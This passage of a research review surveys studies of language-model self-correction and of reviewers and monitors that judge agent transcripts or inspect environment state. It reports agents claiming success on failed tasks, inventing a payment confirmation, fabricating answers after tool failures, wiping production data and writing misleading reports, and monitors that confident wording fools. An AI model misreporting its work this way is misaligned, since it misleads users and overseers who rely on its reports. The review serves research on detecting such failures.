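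Tsui attributes the blind spot to a shortage of corrections in the models' training data. Developers teach a model to answer questions partly by training it on example replies, most of which are polished. In the ordinary collections that Tsui examined, a typical reply contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the median number of these words per reply was 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 replies from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

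These figures all concern planted errors. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The errors they caught are ones they could have caught in their own replies. For the rest, the test cannot show whether the model lacked the knowledge. Presenting an answer as someone else's work therefore helps, but models still miss most of the natural errors they had left uncorrected.

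### Where a second pass works

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* returns to the exceptions in the survey by Kamoi and colleagues and measures how large they are. It reports tests of five models from 2025 and early 2026 on six benchmarks:

- SAT, or Boolean satisfiability: 234 logic problems in which the model must make a set of statements true together.
- BIG-Bench Extra Hard: a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, with about 500 open questions and 400 multiple-choice ones.
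- Humanity's Last Exam: 200 multiple-choice questions at expert level.
- Wordle, Hangman and Codenames: three word games.

For SAT and the word games, the model answered, and a second prompt then showed it the task and its answer and asked it to keep or change the answer. For the other two benchmarks, the researchers added a separate critique between these steps, as Huang and colleagues had done. Several review prompts presented the answer as a "proposed solution" or another player's suggestion, so the model was not reviewing text in its own reply. Given what Tsui found, this may have helped.

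SAT is an extreme case of a task that is hard to solve and easy to check. One problem in the benchmark has 19 true-or-false variables and 40 clauses such as "x1 is true or x15 is false". A solution must satisfy every clause. The variables can be set in 524,288 ways, but checking one setting takes only 40 short steps.

On these problems, the second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average. Mistral Large improved from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. The table shows how answers changed on SAT and the two question benchmarks. The first number in each cell is the percentage of all answers that went from wrong to right, and the second is the percentage that went from right to wrong.

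| Model | SAT | Extra Hard, open | Extra Hard, multiple choice | Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 12.7 / 4.1 | 8.5 / 9.75 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 12.75 / 13.25 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 7.0 / 3.25 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 15.5 / 9.75 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro; 2.5 Pro for Last Exam) | 3.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 0.4 | 4.0 / 2.93 | 10.56 / 9.32 |

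The second pass changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong on SAT, and up to 13.25% elsewhere. These percentages understate the share of right answers lost, because they also count answers that were wrong to begin with. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 first got 11% of the questions right, and the second pass changed about three quarters of those to wrong answers. Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also lost more than half of their right answers. The models had so few right answers at first that many may have been lucky guesses, and the second pass may have been little more than another guess.

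On SAT, the models repaired between half and all of their wrong first answers. In the other three columns, they repaired between 9% and 27%. It is therefore fair to say that these models rarely catch their own errors on hard questions without an easy check, but this is not true of SAT.

Whether a second pass helps overall also depends on how many errors there are to repair. Let $e$ be the share of first answers that are wrong, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy changes by

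$$e\,r - (1-e)\,s$$

which is positive only if $e > s/(r+s)$. For Mistral Large on SAT, $r$ is about 0.50 and $s$ about 0.06, so a second pass pays off if more than about 11% of the answers are wrong. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice questions of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, $r$ is about 0.20 and $s$ about 0.38, so the threshold is 66%. It got 65% wrong and lost half a point. The same arithmetic makes it hard for a strong model to gain anything. GPT-4 began with only 4.5% of its GSM8K answers wrong, so spoiling one right answer in twenty would have cost it more than repairing every error could gain.

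The second pass still raised the score in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and test, counting the two halves of BIG-Bench Extra Hard separately. The rise was statistically significant in 19 of them. The clearest failure was Claude Haiku 4.5 at Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue that should point to some words and not others. The model replaced its clue 98.7% of the time, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

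To find out why gains differed, the researchers had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, rate each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard for how easy its answers are to check. The average gain rose with this rating (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match) and with how much reasoning the task requires (0.54). Logic-grid puzzles gained 16.2 points, while film recommendations, which rated low on both, lost 4.3. The relationship is loose, however. A task about matching brackets rated highest for checkability but gained only 3.1 points, and for two of the five models the correlation with checkability was not statistically significant.

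The SAT result has two weaknesses. Unlike the first prompt, the review prompt tells the model to check the clauses one by one. This instruction adds no facts about the problem, but including it in the first prompt might achieve part of the gain without a second pass. The study also did not compare the second pass with majority voting, so it does not show that reviewing is the best use of the extra computation.

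### Models trained to check themselves

The early experiments relied on prompts, and most of the models they tested had not been trained to correct themselves. Kamoi and colleagues note that this changed after their survey, with models such as OpenAI's o1, which learned through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to recognise and fix mistakes while working on a problem. Such a model may correct itself before it gives its first answer. This could be why Gemini Pro improved less than the weaker models in the five-model study.

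*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) showed why it is difficult to train a model to correct itself. A model trained on examples of successful corrections learned to make few changes or none. It also got better at correcting the fixed set of errors in the examples but worse at correcting its own. Plain reinforcement learning had a similar problem, because a model can earn just as much reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it.

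Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards a correct second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would have written, so that there are still errors to correct. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The model gains by fixing an error, loses by spoiling a right answer, and gets no bonus for leaving things as they were. The method needs correct answers during training but not afterwards.

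Before training, a second attempt lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash on maths problems from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, a second attempt raised it from 60.0% to 64.4%. Most of this change came from leaving right answers alone. The share of all problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The trained model still corrected only 14.5% of its wrong first answers in maths. In programming, a trained Gemini 1.0 Pro corrected about a third.

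Later studies train models to check answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models either to solve maths problems or to judge whether their own solutions were right. They tested the models' judgement on solutions by another model. In the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), training on solving left accuracy at judging at about 46%, while training on judging raised it to 62%. In the 3-billion-parameter model, training on solving lowered this accuracy from 59.8% to 55.2%. The models trained only on judging also became about as good at solving problems as those trained on solving. In the largest model (7 billion parameters), both kinds of training improved judgement by about the same amount, so the advantage of training on judging may not carry over to larger models.

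In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) found that when a model repeatedly revised its answers using an untrained checker's critiques, the scores the checker gave rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat. However, the same model could often find an error when it had a correct solution to compare with. They therefore trained the checker, without access to the solution, to give the same feedback as a copy that had it. After training, the checker works without any solutions.

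On science questions that it had failed in every earlier attempt, Qwen3-8B answered 1.5% correctly without checking, 2.1% with an untrained checker and 21.0% with a trained one. On a somewhat easier set, it answered 11.5%, 11.4% and 42.4% correctly. On hard maths problems, accuracy was up to twice as high with the trained checker as with the untrained one. These gains are large, but even with the trained checker the model still failed nearly four in five of the hardest science questions.

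*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, including ones trained to reason, accuracy falls once self-correction goes beyond a certain length. Chen and colleagues cite analyses in which most of the apparent checks in a model's reasoning had little effect on its final answer, so a passage that begins with "let me verify" is weak evidence that the model verified anything.

### From reasoning problems to agents

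The prompt for a SAT problem contains every clause, so a careful reader can check a proposed answer without any other information. The statement of a maths problem also determines the answer, although checking an answer may be as hard as solving the problem. When a model answers a HotpotQA question from memory, the prompt does not contain the facts, so the model can check its answer only against what it learned in training. Neither the transcript of the "make clean" run nor any training data records whether src/utils.c still exists, so training a model to check its work cannot help it find out.

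Some checks on an agent's work resemble SAT, such as comparing the household budget report with the account data already in the transcript. A reviewer can also compare a tool call with an explicit limit in the user's request, such as "don't email anyone outside the company". The SAT results give some reason to expect that models can do these checks well.

But someone reviewing a transcript, unlike someone checking a SAT solution, has no complete list of conditions to check. The reviewer of the "make clean" run, for example, isn't told that src/utils.c must still exist.

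A second pass is also less likely to be worthwhile when damage is rare. On the clear requests in SABench, 4.1% of the successful runs contained an unauthorised change. If a second pass repaired half of those, it would have to spoil fewer than about 2% of the good runs to be worthwhile, assuming that spoiling a good run is as bad as leaving a damaged one. Most of the models stayed below that rate on SAT, but almost none did on the other question sets. An agent that "corrects" good work could also cause new damage, because its corrections are actions.

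In all of these experiments, a better second answer replaces the first. An agent that has deleted a file cannot undo the deletion by rewriting its closing message. Rethinking helps mainly if it produces a warning that leads someone to inspect or restore the files, so error detection matters most. Improved answers don't prove that the model detected an error. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, had a small model, Mistral-7B, revise its text to make it less toxic, then asked it to pick the less toxic of two of its own versions. It picked correctly less often than it had successfully improved the text.

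## Experiments in which a reviewer reads only the transcript

A reviewer with a transcript can check the agent's words against tool outputs, which a model that only rethinks its answer cannot do. In experiments published in 2026, some reviewing models did little better than guessing even with this evidence, while another caught every fault of several kinds. The results depend on where the evidence is and what the researchers told the reviewer to look for.

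### Failures reported as successes

The largest of these experiments, Advani's study of false success, covers 9,876 runs by agents from eight model families on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks. The final state was wrong in 1,730 of the runs.

To find out which agents had claimed success despite failing, Advani searched their closing messages for two sets of phrases. The first set signals completion ("successfully", "all set"), and the second signals failure or a handover ("I cannot", "unable to process"). A failed run counts as a false success if its closing message contains phrases from the first set but none from the second, and as an honest failure if the reverse is true. A human check of 200 labelled runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

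The study also covers 1,879 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. Here the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Advani left out runs that ended without a status and agent designs that always write "success".

Agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of the failed airline and shop runs, 3% of the failed telecom runs and 75.8% of the AppWorld runs. In the telecom jobs, the simulated customer can also check the state, which may discourage false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with 15 false successes. The AppWorld figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Among the newer models on τ²-bench, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model.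 Its written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked, without any check that it had.

### How confident language misled the reviewers

Advani then gave about 300 of the τ²-bench runs to five reviewing models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model classified whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence rating. With the full transcript, the models' AUROC for separating false successes from real ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.58. The highest AUROC under any prompt was 0.64, for Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed.

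The reviewers' errors came partly from how the agents described their own results. Three of the reviewers rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure.

But tone cannot be the whole explanation. Without the closing message, four of the five reviewers improved, mostly by a little, and DeepSeek-R1 got worse. When Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results, the best score was 0.61. Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.63, barely better than guessing, even when it received the full transcript and the benchmark's own list of expected actions. Comparing a transcript with a list seems similar to the easy checks that models do well on logic problems.

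The AppWorld result is weaker evidence, although its best AUROC was even lower, at 0.54. The reviewers saw only the sequence of calls, such as a request to read a shopping cart, without the results. All 200 runs in the test had failed, and the score measures whether reviewers could separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. A perfect reviewer would have answered "not completed" every time, which would not have separated the two groups. The result does suggest that reviewers preferred the wrong runs, since Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.37. Advani attributes this to long sequences of calls, which looked like thorough work.

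### What word counts can pick up

Much simpler classifiers did better on the same kinds of record. Advani trained them to predict false success from counts of words and word pairs. On tasks absent from the training data, one reached an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld, where it counted calls instead of words. So the transcripts contained statistical signs of false success that the reviewing models did not use.

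The AppWorld score again needs care because every run in that collection had failed, so the classifier was predicting whether a failing agent would write "success" or "fail", which is already visible in the status. The τ²-bench score is more useful, because there the classifier separated false successes from real ones. It also seems to have learned more than the phrases Advani used for labelling. Although "successfully" is among its strongest signs, hiding the 30 strongest changed its score by only 0.001, and a version trained without the closing messages did almost as well as one trained only on those messages.

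Advani also reports that, when each flags 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best reviewing model catches 13%. These figures can't come from the same mix of runs, because the model's flags were right more often than the classifier's (58% against 50%). If both had flagged the same number of runs from the same set, the model would have caught more false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the fairer comparison.

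Even a good classifier of this kind has no evidence about the database in a particular run, since it gives identical transcripts the same score whatever the database contains. It could learn how failed runs in these jobs tend to read only because a program had already inspected the final states of thousands of earlier runs. When Advani trained it on airline jobs and tested it on shop jobs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. A high score is therefore a reason to suspect a run and inspect it.

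### Faults that careful reading finds

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested a reviewer on faults whose evidence was certain to be in the transcript. A scripted agent handled refund requests at a simulated support desk, always following the same written procedure. To create each fault, Mohammadi made one change to a correct run, such as skipping the customer eligibility check, and replayed it. This gave 300 faulty runs, each with a matching clean run, and 100 clean runs to judge alongside them.

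The twins make it possible to separate detection from general suspicion. If $\hat{y}(\tau)$ is 1 when the reviewer flags run $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\tau_0$ is the clean twin of the faulty run $\tau$, the paired score is the average of

$$\hat{y}(\tau) - \hat{y}(\tau_0)$$

over the faulty runs whose twins the reviewer also judged. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. That looks like partial detection, but it flagged the clean twins equally often, so its paired score was zero.

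When the same model saw every step and was instructed to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. The paired score fell from 1.00 to 0.69 when the model still saw every step but was instructed to judge only the reply, so the instructions matter as well as the evidence. Model size matters too, since an 8-billion-parameter model flagged every clean run.

This reviewer did much better than Advani's, even though some of those were larger and also had a prompt to go through the run step by step. The most likely reason is that the support desk is simpler. Its correct procedure has six steps, and the reviewer had that procedure in its prompt, so it could check the transcript for each step. Customer-service conversations on τ²-bench are more varied, and a wrong refund or booking can follow a sequence of steps that looks normal.

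Mohammadi's reviewer was also poor at catching invented promises, a task that needs no knowledge of procedure. In 50 runs, the final reply made a promise that nothing in the transcript supported, using one of four sentences. The reviewer flagged one of these sentences every time it appeared, but flagged the other three in only one of the 42 runs that contained them.

### When part of the record is missing

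Reviewers often receive less than the full transcript, because harnesses shorten long histories and agents hand work to other agents. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured how this affects reviewers' judgments. They had seven models review about 2,200 recorded runs or pairs of runs, first with the original record and then with part of it hidden.

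When the researchers merged several steps into one, 31.0% of the verdicts that had been right with the original record became wrong or unusable. The figure was 30.9% when part of the work appeared only as a result from a helper agent, and 20.3% when a short marker replaced the early history. How the reviewers failed depended on the method of review. The table gives the results for merged steps, as percentages of the verdicts that had been right.

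| Method of review | Wrong verdict | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 15.8 | 0.7 |
| List the evidence, then judge | 10.6 | 24.0 |
| List the evidence, judge, then audit the verdict | 9.4 | 39.9 |

The careful methods lose more verdicts overall, mostly because the reviewer declines to give one. Declining is often right when evidence is hidden, and it warns people to look for the missing part. A reviewer that judges directly almost never gives this warning.

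When Sheshanarayana and Goli restored the hidden parts, the reviewers recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. The researchers ran a smaller experiment, with two models and two benchmarks, to test whether the evidence itself made the difference. Asking the reviewers again without restoring anything recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts. Restoring the names of the actions and tools, without their contents, recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring everything recovered 74% to 83%. Some of the original loss therefore came from instability in the reviewers, but most of it depended on the contents of the record.

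Reading the full transcript doesn't help a reviewer if the transcript lacks the necessary evidence. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a small pilot study in which an agent repeatedly revised a piece of work. The study measured the agent's success with simulated users that the agent could not reach. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the rounds brought no gain or made things worse. A separate reviewer read the work, each change and its own earlier verdicts, but not the users' responses. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had made things worse. On a comparison task where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the same reviewer made no such errors.

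### Agents' own reports of database damage

A closing report is an agent's own account of its transcript. These reports can be fairly good when the damage comes from a command the agent typed. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested small open models on nine database systems. They gave the models ordinary requests, such as clearing out a test area or freeing disk space, that carried hidden hazards, and measured damage by comparing the state before and after each run.

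In the main experiment, 739 runs caused damage. In 123 of these the agent never wrote a report, nearly always because it ran out of turns. A program searched the reports from the other 616 runs for the name of something that had changed. It flagged 49 as leaving out or denying the change, but Kaya and colleagues read those and found that 23 were accurate. That leaves 26 misleading reports, or 4.2% of the 616. The true number may be higher, because nobody read the reports that the program passed, and a report can name the right table and still describe the change wrongly.

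The agents could query the database again or list its contents at any time before reporting, and the count does not separate those that did from those that didn't, so these results do not isolate the effect of rereading. But most agents would not have needed to look again, since an agent that types the command to delete a table has the table's name in its transcript.

Naming a change is also much easier than recognising it as damage. One task asked agents to remove everything not on a list of tables in use. The list left out a backup copy of the orders, and many agents deleted the backup. A report that the backup table is gone would pass the program's test even if the agent presented the deletion as a successful clean-up.

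Valkey stores data in numbered databases, and every connection starts in database 0. The production data was in database 0 and the test data was in database 1, as a note given to the agents explained. In 23 runs, the agents sent the command to empty the current database without first switching to database 1, which wiped the production data. A careful reviewer could find this mistake by comparing the note with the list of commands, without querying anything. An agent that missed the point of the note while working might miss it again when writing its report.

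### Checking answers against tool outputs

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a monitor that does part of this comparison in ordinary code. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made tools fail in nine ways. In 17.3% of 2,100 runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. With the monitor, this fell to 10.8%, and the share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

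When the agent submits an answer, the monitor extracts the main values and looks for them in the recorded tool outputs. For sums, averages and counts, it also repeats the calculation on the rows that the agent retrieved. It rejects the answer if none of the values appears in the outputs or if the calculation gives a different result. A language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. In an early version, a model judged directly whether an answer was fabricated, and this worked badly. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

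The monitor's checks use the transcript and do not query the environment. But the monitor also advises the agent after a tool error, and the agent can revise its answer once after a rejection. The advice may be to retry a call or try another source, which can give the agent fresh observations. The improvement of 6.5 percentage points therefore reflects both the transcript checks and the agent's subsequent actions.

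The monitor helped least when a tool returned incomplete data without an error. In one run, the agent received only half of the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750. The sum was correct for the rows in the transcript, so checking the answer against them found nothing wrong. For such faults, the monitor lowered the share of fabricated answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%, partly because it starts supervising step by step only after a visible error. It never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with these faults.

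### A separate search for side effects

Most reviewers in these experiments had to decide whether the agent had done the task, a question that does not direct them to look for other changes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a reviewer for agents that operate websites, which looks for such changes separately. It first writes a list of criteria from the user's request, before it sees the run, and then scores the run against them. Because nobody can list in advance every way a task might go wrong, it searches in a later pass for consequential actions that the user did not request, such as adding an extra item to the shopping cart or signing up for a service.

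The verifier's evidence is the recorded actions and screenshots. These recordings contain more information than the output of most command-line tools, since a page the agent opened for one purpose may also show an unwanted item in the cart. The verifier ranks the screenshots by relevance to each criterion, so it can use a screenshot from early in a long run.

Rosset and colleagues compared its overall verdicts with human ones on two sets of 140 and 106 runs. It passed only 1% and 8% of the runs that people had marked as failures, but rejected nearly a third of those they had marked as successes. In the 106-run set, people changed 16.6% of their verdicts after seeing its reasoning, nearly always because it had pointed out a failure they had missed.

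These figures cover the whole verifier and do not show how many side effects the separate pass catches. The human raters who judged the 106 runs also worked from the recordings. If an agent changed an account setting that no screenshot showed, both the verifier and the raters would miss it, and their verdicts would count as agreement.

### Claims with no observation behind them

In any complete transcript, a reviewer can check whether a claim about the environment's state is based on an observation. For each claim, the reviewer finds the last action that could have affected what the claim describes, then looks for a later tool output that shows the result. That output may support the claim, contradict it, or be missing.

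*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, describes a flight-booking run that shows why reviewing only the transcript is useful. The agent clicked the "Pay" button on a travel website. The browser tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed, but the agent waited instead, then said it could see a message confirming that the payment was complete. No tool output contained that message, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form.

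The agent clicked again and, without taking a snapshot, described a page of reservation details it had not seen. It then created two real calendar events marked as confirmed and told the user the booking was complete. A reviewer reading only the transcript can't be certain whether the final click worked, but it can establish that the agent never saw a confirmation. That is enough reason to look at the site before telling the user anything.

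Baek and colleagues report that their reviewing model generally caught claims of this sort when the tool calls showed that a step was missing. In one case, the agent wrote in a welcome email that the staff handbook was attached, and the reviewer noted that the call to send the email contained no attachment. This reviewer answered narrow questions written for each task, which may help explain why it did better than Advani's reviewers. Mohammadi's reviewer mostly overlooked invented promises, which shows that a model does not reliably make this check even when the evidence is available.

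Because this check covers only the agent's claims, it finds unmentioned damage only by luck. It would not find the damage in the "make clean" run, where the agent made no claim about src/utils.c. A reviewer should still mark the claim that the old build files are gone as unsupported.

### From other reviewers to the agent itself

Most of the reviewers in these experiments were separate models or programs, so the results do not directly measure how well an agent reviews its own run. The limit on what a transcript can reveal applies to any reader, including the agent that produced it. The results on missing records probably apply to self-review too, at least in long runs, where the harness may have replaced the agent's early history with a summary.

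The success rates are less likely to carry over to self-review. The monitor built by Kaynar and colleagues used a stronger model than any of the agents it monitored. In Tsui's experiments, models corrected an error in their own reply much less often than the same error in a user's message, which is a reason to expect worse results from self-review. An agent that ended with a confident closing message would also be rereading the kind of text that misled Advani's reviewers.

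An agent may know more than an outside reviewer about what it meant to do, and some checking during the run seems to help. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, the share of fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

The most direct evidence comes from agents that had to judge their own work. In Advani's AppWorld collection, agents reported failure in 454 of the 1,879 failed runs, a recall of about 24%. Nobody had asked these older models to reread the transcript carefully first, so a deliberate review might do better. In the pilot by Park and Choi, the agent approved all of its own changes. The separate reviewer rejected some changes, but these included 38% of the real improvements, so handing the record to another model made the review stricter without making it reliable.

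## Experiments comparing transcript reviewers with reviewers that inspect the environment

The most direct way to measure what inspecting the environment adds is to ask one model the same question about the same runs and vary only the evidence it sees. Setia and colleagues did this for judgments of harm, and other groups have run similar comparisons for task completion. Reviewers that inspected the environment usually did better, though the difference ranged from very large to slightly negative. In the completion studies, some of the gain came from recognising good work rather than catching bad work.

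### One definition of harm, different evidence

Setia and colleagues gave a model a general definition of harm and asked it to judge finished runs. As the transcript reviewer, it received the user's instruction, every tool call and the agent's final message. As the state reviewer, it received read-only tools for inspecting the environment instead of the transcript and final message. The state reviewer first listed signs of harm to check for, then looked for each one. A combined reviewer had both the tools and the transcript.

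The runs came from three environments:

- **File system:** 45 runs in which an agent with a shell copied private files, installed keyloggers or altered documents. All but one caused real harm.
- **Browser:** 75 runs in which an agent could steal or damage saved passwords and payment cards. Harm occurred in 22 of them.
- **OS-Harm:** 150 desktop runs from an existing safety benchmark, which human annotators had labelled from recordings. They marked 61 as harmful.

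The reviewers differed in computation as well as evidence, because the transcript reviewer made a single call to the model while the state reviewer could make dozens. OS-Harm offered no live machine to inspect, so the state reviewer used recorded screens and copies of the original files instead. The transcript reviewer there also received a description of the final screen, so the two kinds of evidence overlapped.

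### What each reviewer caught

The transcript and state reviewers both returned a verdict on 127 runs with real harm. Both caught the harm in 66 of these runs, only the state reviewer caught it in 33, only the transcript reviewer caught it in 10, and neither caught it in 18. Recall was 60% for the transcript reviewer and 78% for the state reviewer. Flagging a run whenever either reviewer flagged it gave a recall of 86%.

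| Environment | Real harms | Transcript | State | Either of the two | Combined reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 30 | 39 | 41 | 40 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 41 | 39 | 47 | 42 |

The overall percentages depend on the mix of runs. In the browser, the state reviewer caught four times as many harms as the transcript reviewer, but on OS-Harm it caught two fewer and raised more false alarms. The two reviewers disagreed on 24 OS-Harm runs, and the transcript reviewer was right about 17 of them.

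Accidental damage is rare in this collection. In most of the harmful runs, the agent was following an instruction to do harm, either from the user or planted. Only eight of the 127 harms fall under OS-Harm's category for a model's own mistakes. The transcript reviewer caught four of those and the state reviewer caught three. Two more harms, in the file system, were side effects of harmless-sounding instructions, so they most closely match the "make clean" run. The transcript reviewer caught neither and the state reviewer caught one. Ten cases are far too few to show which kind of evidence is better for detecting accidents.

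The OS-Harm labels also favour transcript reviewers. The annotators worked from recordings, so they could have missed damage that the recordings didn't show. If a state reviewer had found such damage, its finding would have been counted as a false alarm.

### Why each source misses harms

In the browser, the transcript reviewer caught none of the 12 cases of damage to stored data, while the state reviewer caught 11. Much of this gap is probably because the effect of a mouse click is much harder to infer from a transcript than the effect of a shell command. In one of these cases, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The transcript recorded that the agent had saved a card, but did not show that it had replaced an existing one.

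Many of the misses in the file system had a different cause. In eight runs, the agent put stolen data in a different folder from the one the benchmark's authors had expected. The transcript contained the copy command each time, but the transcript reviewer flagged only four of these runs, while the state reviewer flagged all eight. A better reader might have caught the other four from the same text. The transcripts therefore did contain evidence of some of the 33 harms that only the state reviewer caught. The wording of a transcript may also sway its reader, but Setia and colleagues tested this on samples too small to settle it.

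The state reviewer also misses some harms. Of the ten that only the transcript reviewer caught, eight were in OS-Harm runs where the agent went along with an instruction it should have refused but left the environment unchanged, so inspecting the state could not reveal the attempt. The other two were in the file system, and the label of one is doubtful because the suspicious entries in that machine's network settings seem to have been there before the agent started. If so, the state reviewer was right to pass the run.

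Neither reviewer caught the keylogger whose effect had not yet appeared, or the deletion that made it look as if the file had never existed. The combined reviewer caught both. For the deletion, it could see the delete command in the transcript and inspect the folder.

Access to the state also helps only if the reviewer looks in the right place. Each file-system task came with a fixed program that inspected the final state, and these programs caught 8 of the 44 harms. Most looked for a particular file at a particular path, but Setia and colleagues had varied the tasks so that the harm ended up elsewhere. The state reviewer could list other folders and investigate what it found.

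### False alarms and cost

On the 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the transcript reviewer raised 6 false alarms and the state reviewer raised 14. Flagging every run that either reviewer flagged produced 15 false alarms. Setia and colleagues suspect that the state reviewer sometimes mistook an environment that looked disturbed for a damaged one, and that requiring it to base each finding on a specific piece of evidence would help.

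Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 are harmful and the OS-Harm rates apply. The transcript reviewer would catch about seven of the 10 harmful runs and raise 69 false alarms. Adding the state reviewer would catch about one more and raise roughly 100 more false alarms. That many extra false alarms might be acceptable if the harm is as serious as deleting a production database, but probably not if it is as minor as misplacing a spreadsheet.

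In the browser, neither reviewer raised a false alarm, but the state reviewer returned no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless runs, usually because it got stuck repeating the same check. Someone would have to review those runs another way.

A person could examine the 16% of OS-Harm runs on which the reviewers disagreed and accept the shared verdict on the other 84%. Those shared verdicts were wrong 15% of the time, whereas flagging a run whenever either reviewer flagged it gave a wrong verdict on 20% of all runs. Both reviewers missed 14 of the 61 harms, so checking only the disagreements would miss them too.

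With GPT-4.1, the state reviewer cost about 51 cents and took 90 seconds per OS-Harm run. With the cheaper DeepSeek model that produced the results above, it cost 3.6 cents and took 148 seconds. Getting separate verdicts also requires one call to the transcript reviewer. Setia and colleagues suggest running the state reviewer once over a set of test tasks to find the harms that existing checks miss, then writing cheap programs to look for those harms in future. They don't recommend the state reviewer for continuous monitoring.

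### Giving one reviewer both sources

A single reviewer given both the transcript and the tools caught fewer harms than the two separate verdicts did together, but the difference was only one harm in the file system, one in the browser and five on OS-Harm.

The combined reviewer, which also had an account of what the agent had done, checked much less than the state reviewer. On the same 150 OS-Harm runs, the state reviewer made an average of 24.1 tool calls, 18.5 of which gathered evidence. The combined reviewer averaged 12.6 calls, 7.4 of which gathered evidence. Both had the same budget, but the combined reviewer left more of it unused. In one browser run, the state reviewer found the harm, but the combined reviewer passed the run.

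The combined reviewer can reasonably make fewer checks, because the transcript answers some questions that the state reviewer has to investigate. It cost only 2.1 cents per run with the DeepSeek model. According to the paper's abstract, it missed more harms than the state reviewer, but the tables show this only for the browser, where it missed two and the state reviewer missed one. It missed fewer in the other two environments. With GPT-4.1, on half of the OS-Harm runs, the combined reviewer caught 23 of 30 harms, compared with 18 for the state reviewer, 20 for the transcript reviewer and 25 for the state and transcript reviewers together. The results support keeping the verdicts separate when the extra cost is acceptable, but they don't show that a transcript makes a reviewer with tools worse.

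Like the combined reviewer, an agent that reviews its own run already has the transcript, so it might also stop checking early. But none of the reviewers in these comparisons had carried out the runs they judged, so the experiments do not measure how an agent behaves when it reviews its own run.

### The same model with and without tools

Larger studies have compared reviewers on the narrower question of whether the agent completed its task. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office documents. For everything except the web research, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state. A reviewing model then judged each run either from the record alone or with tools for inspecting that state.

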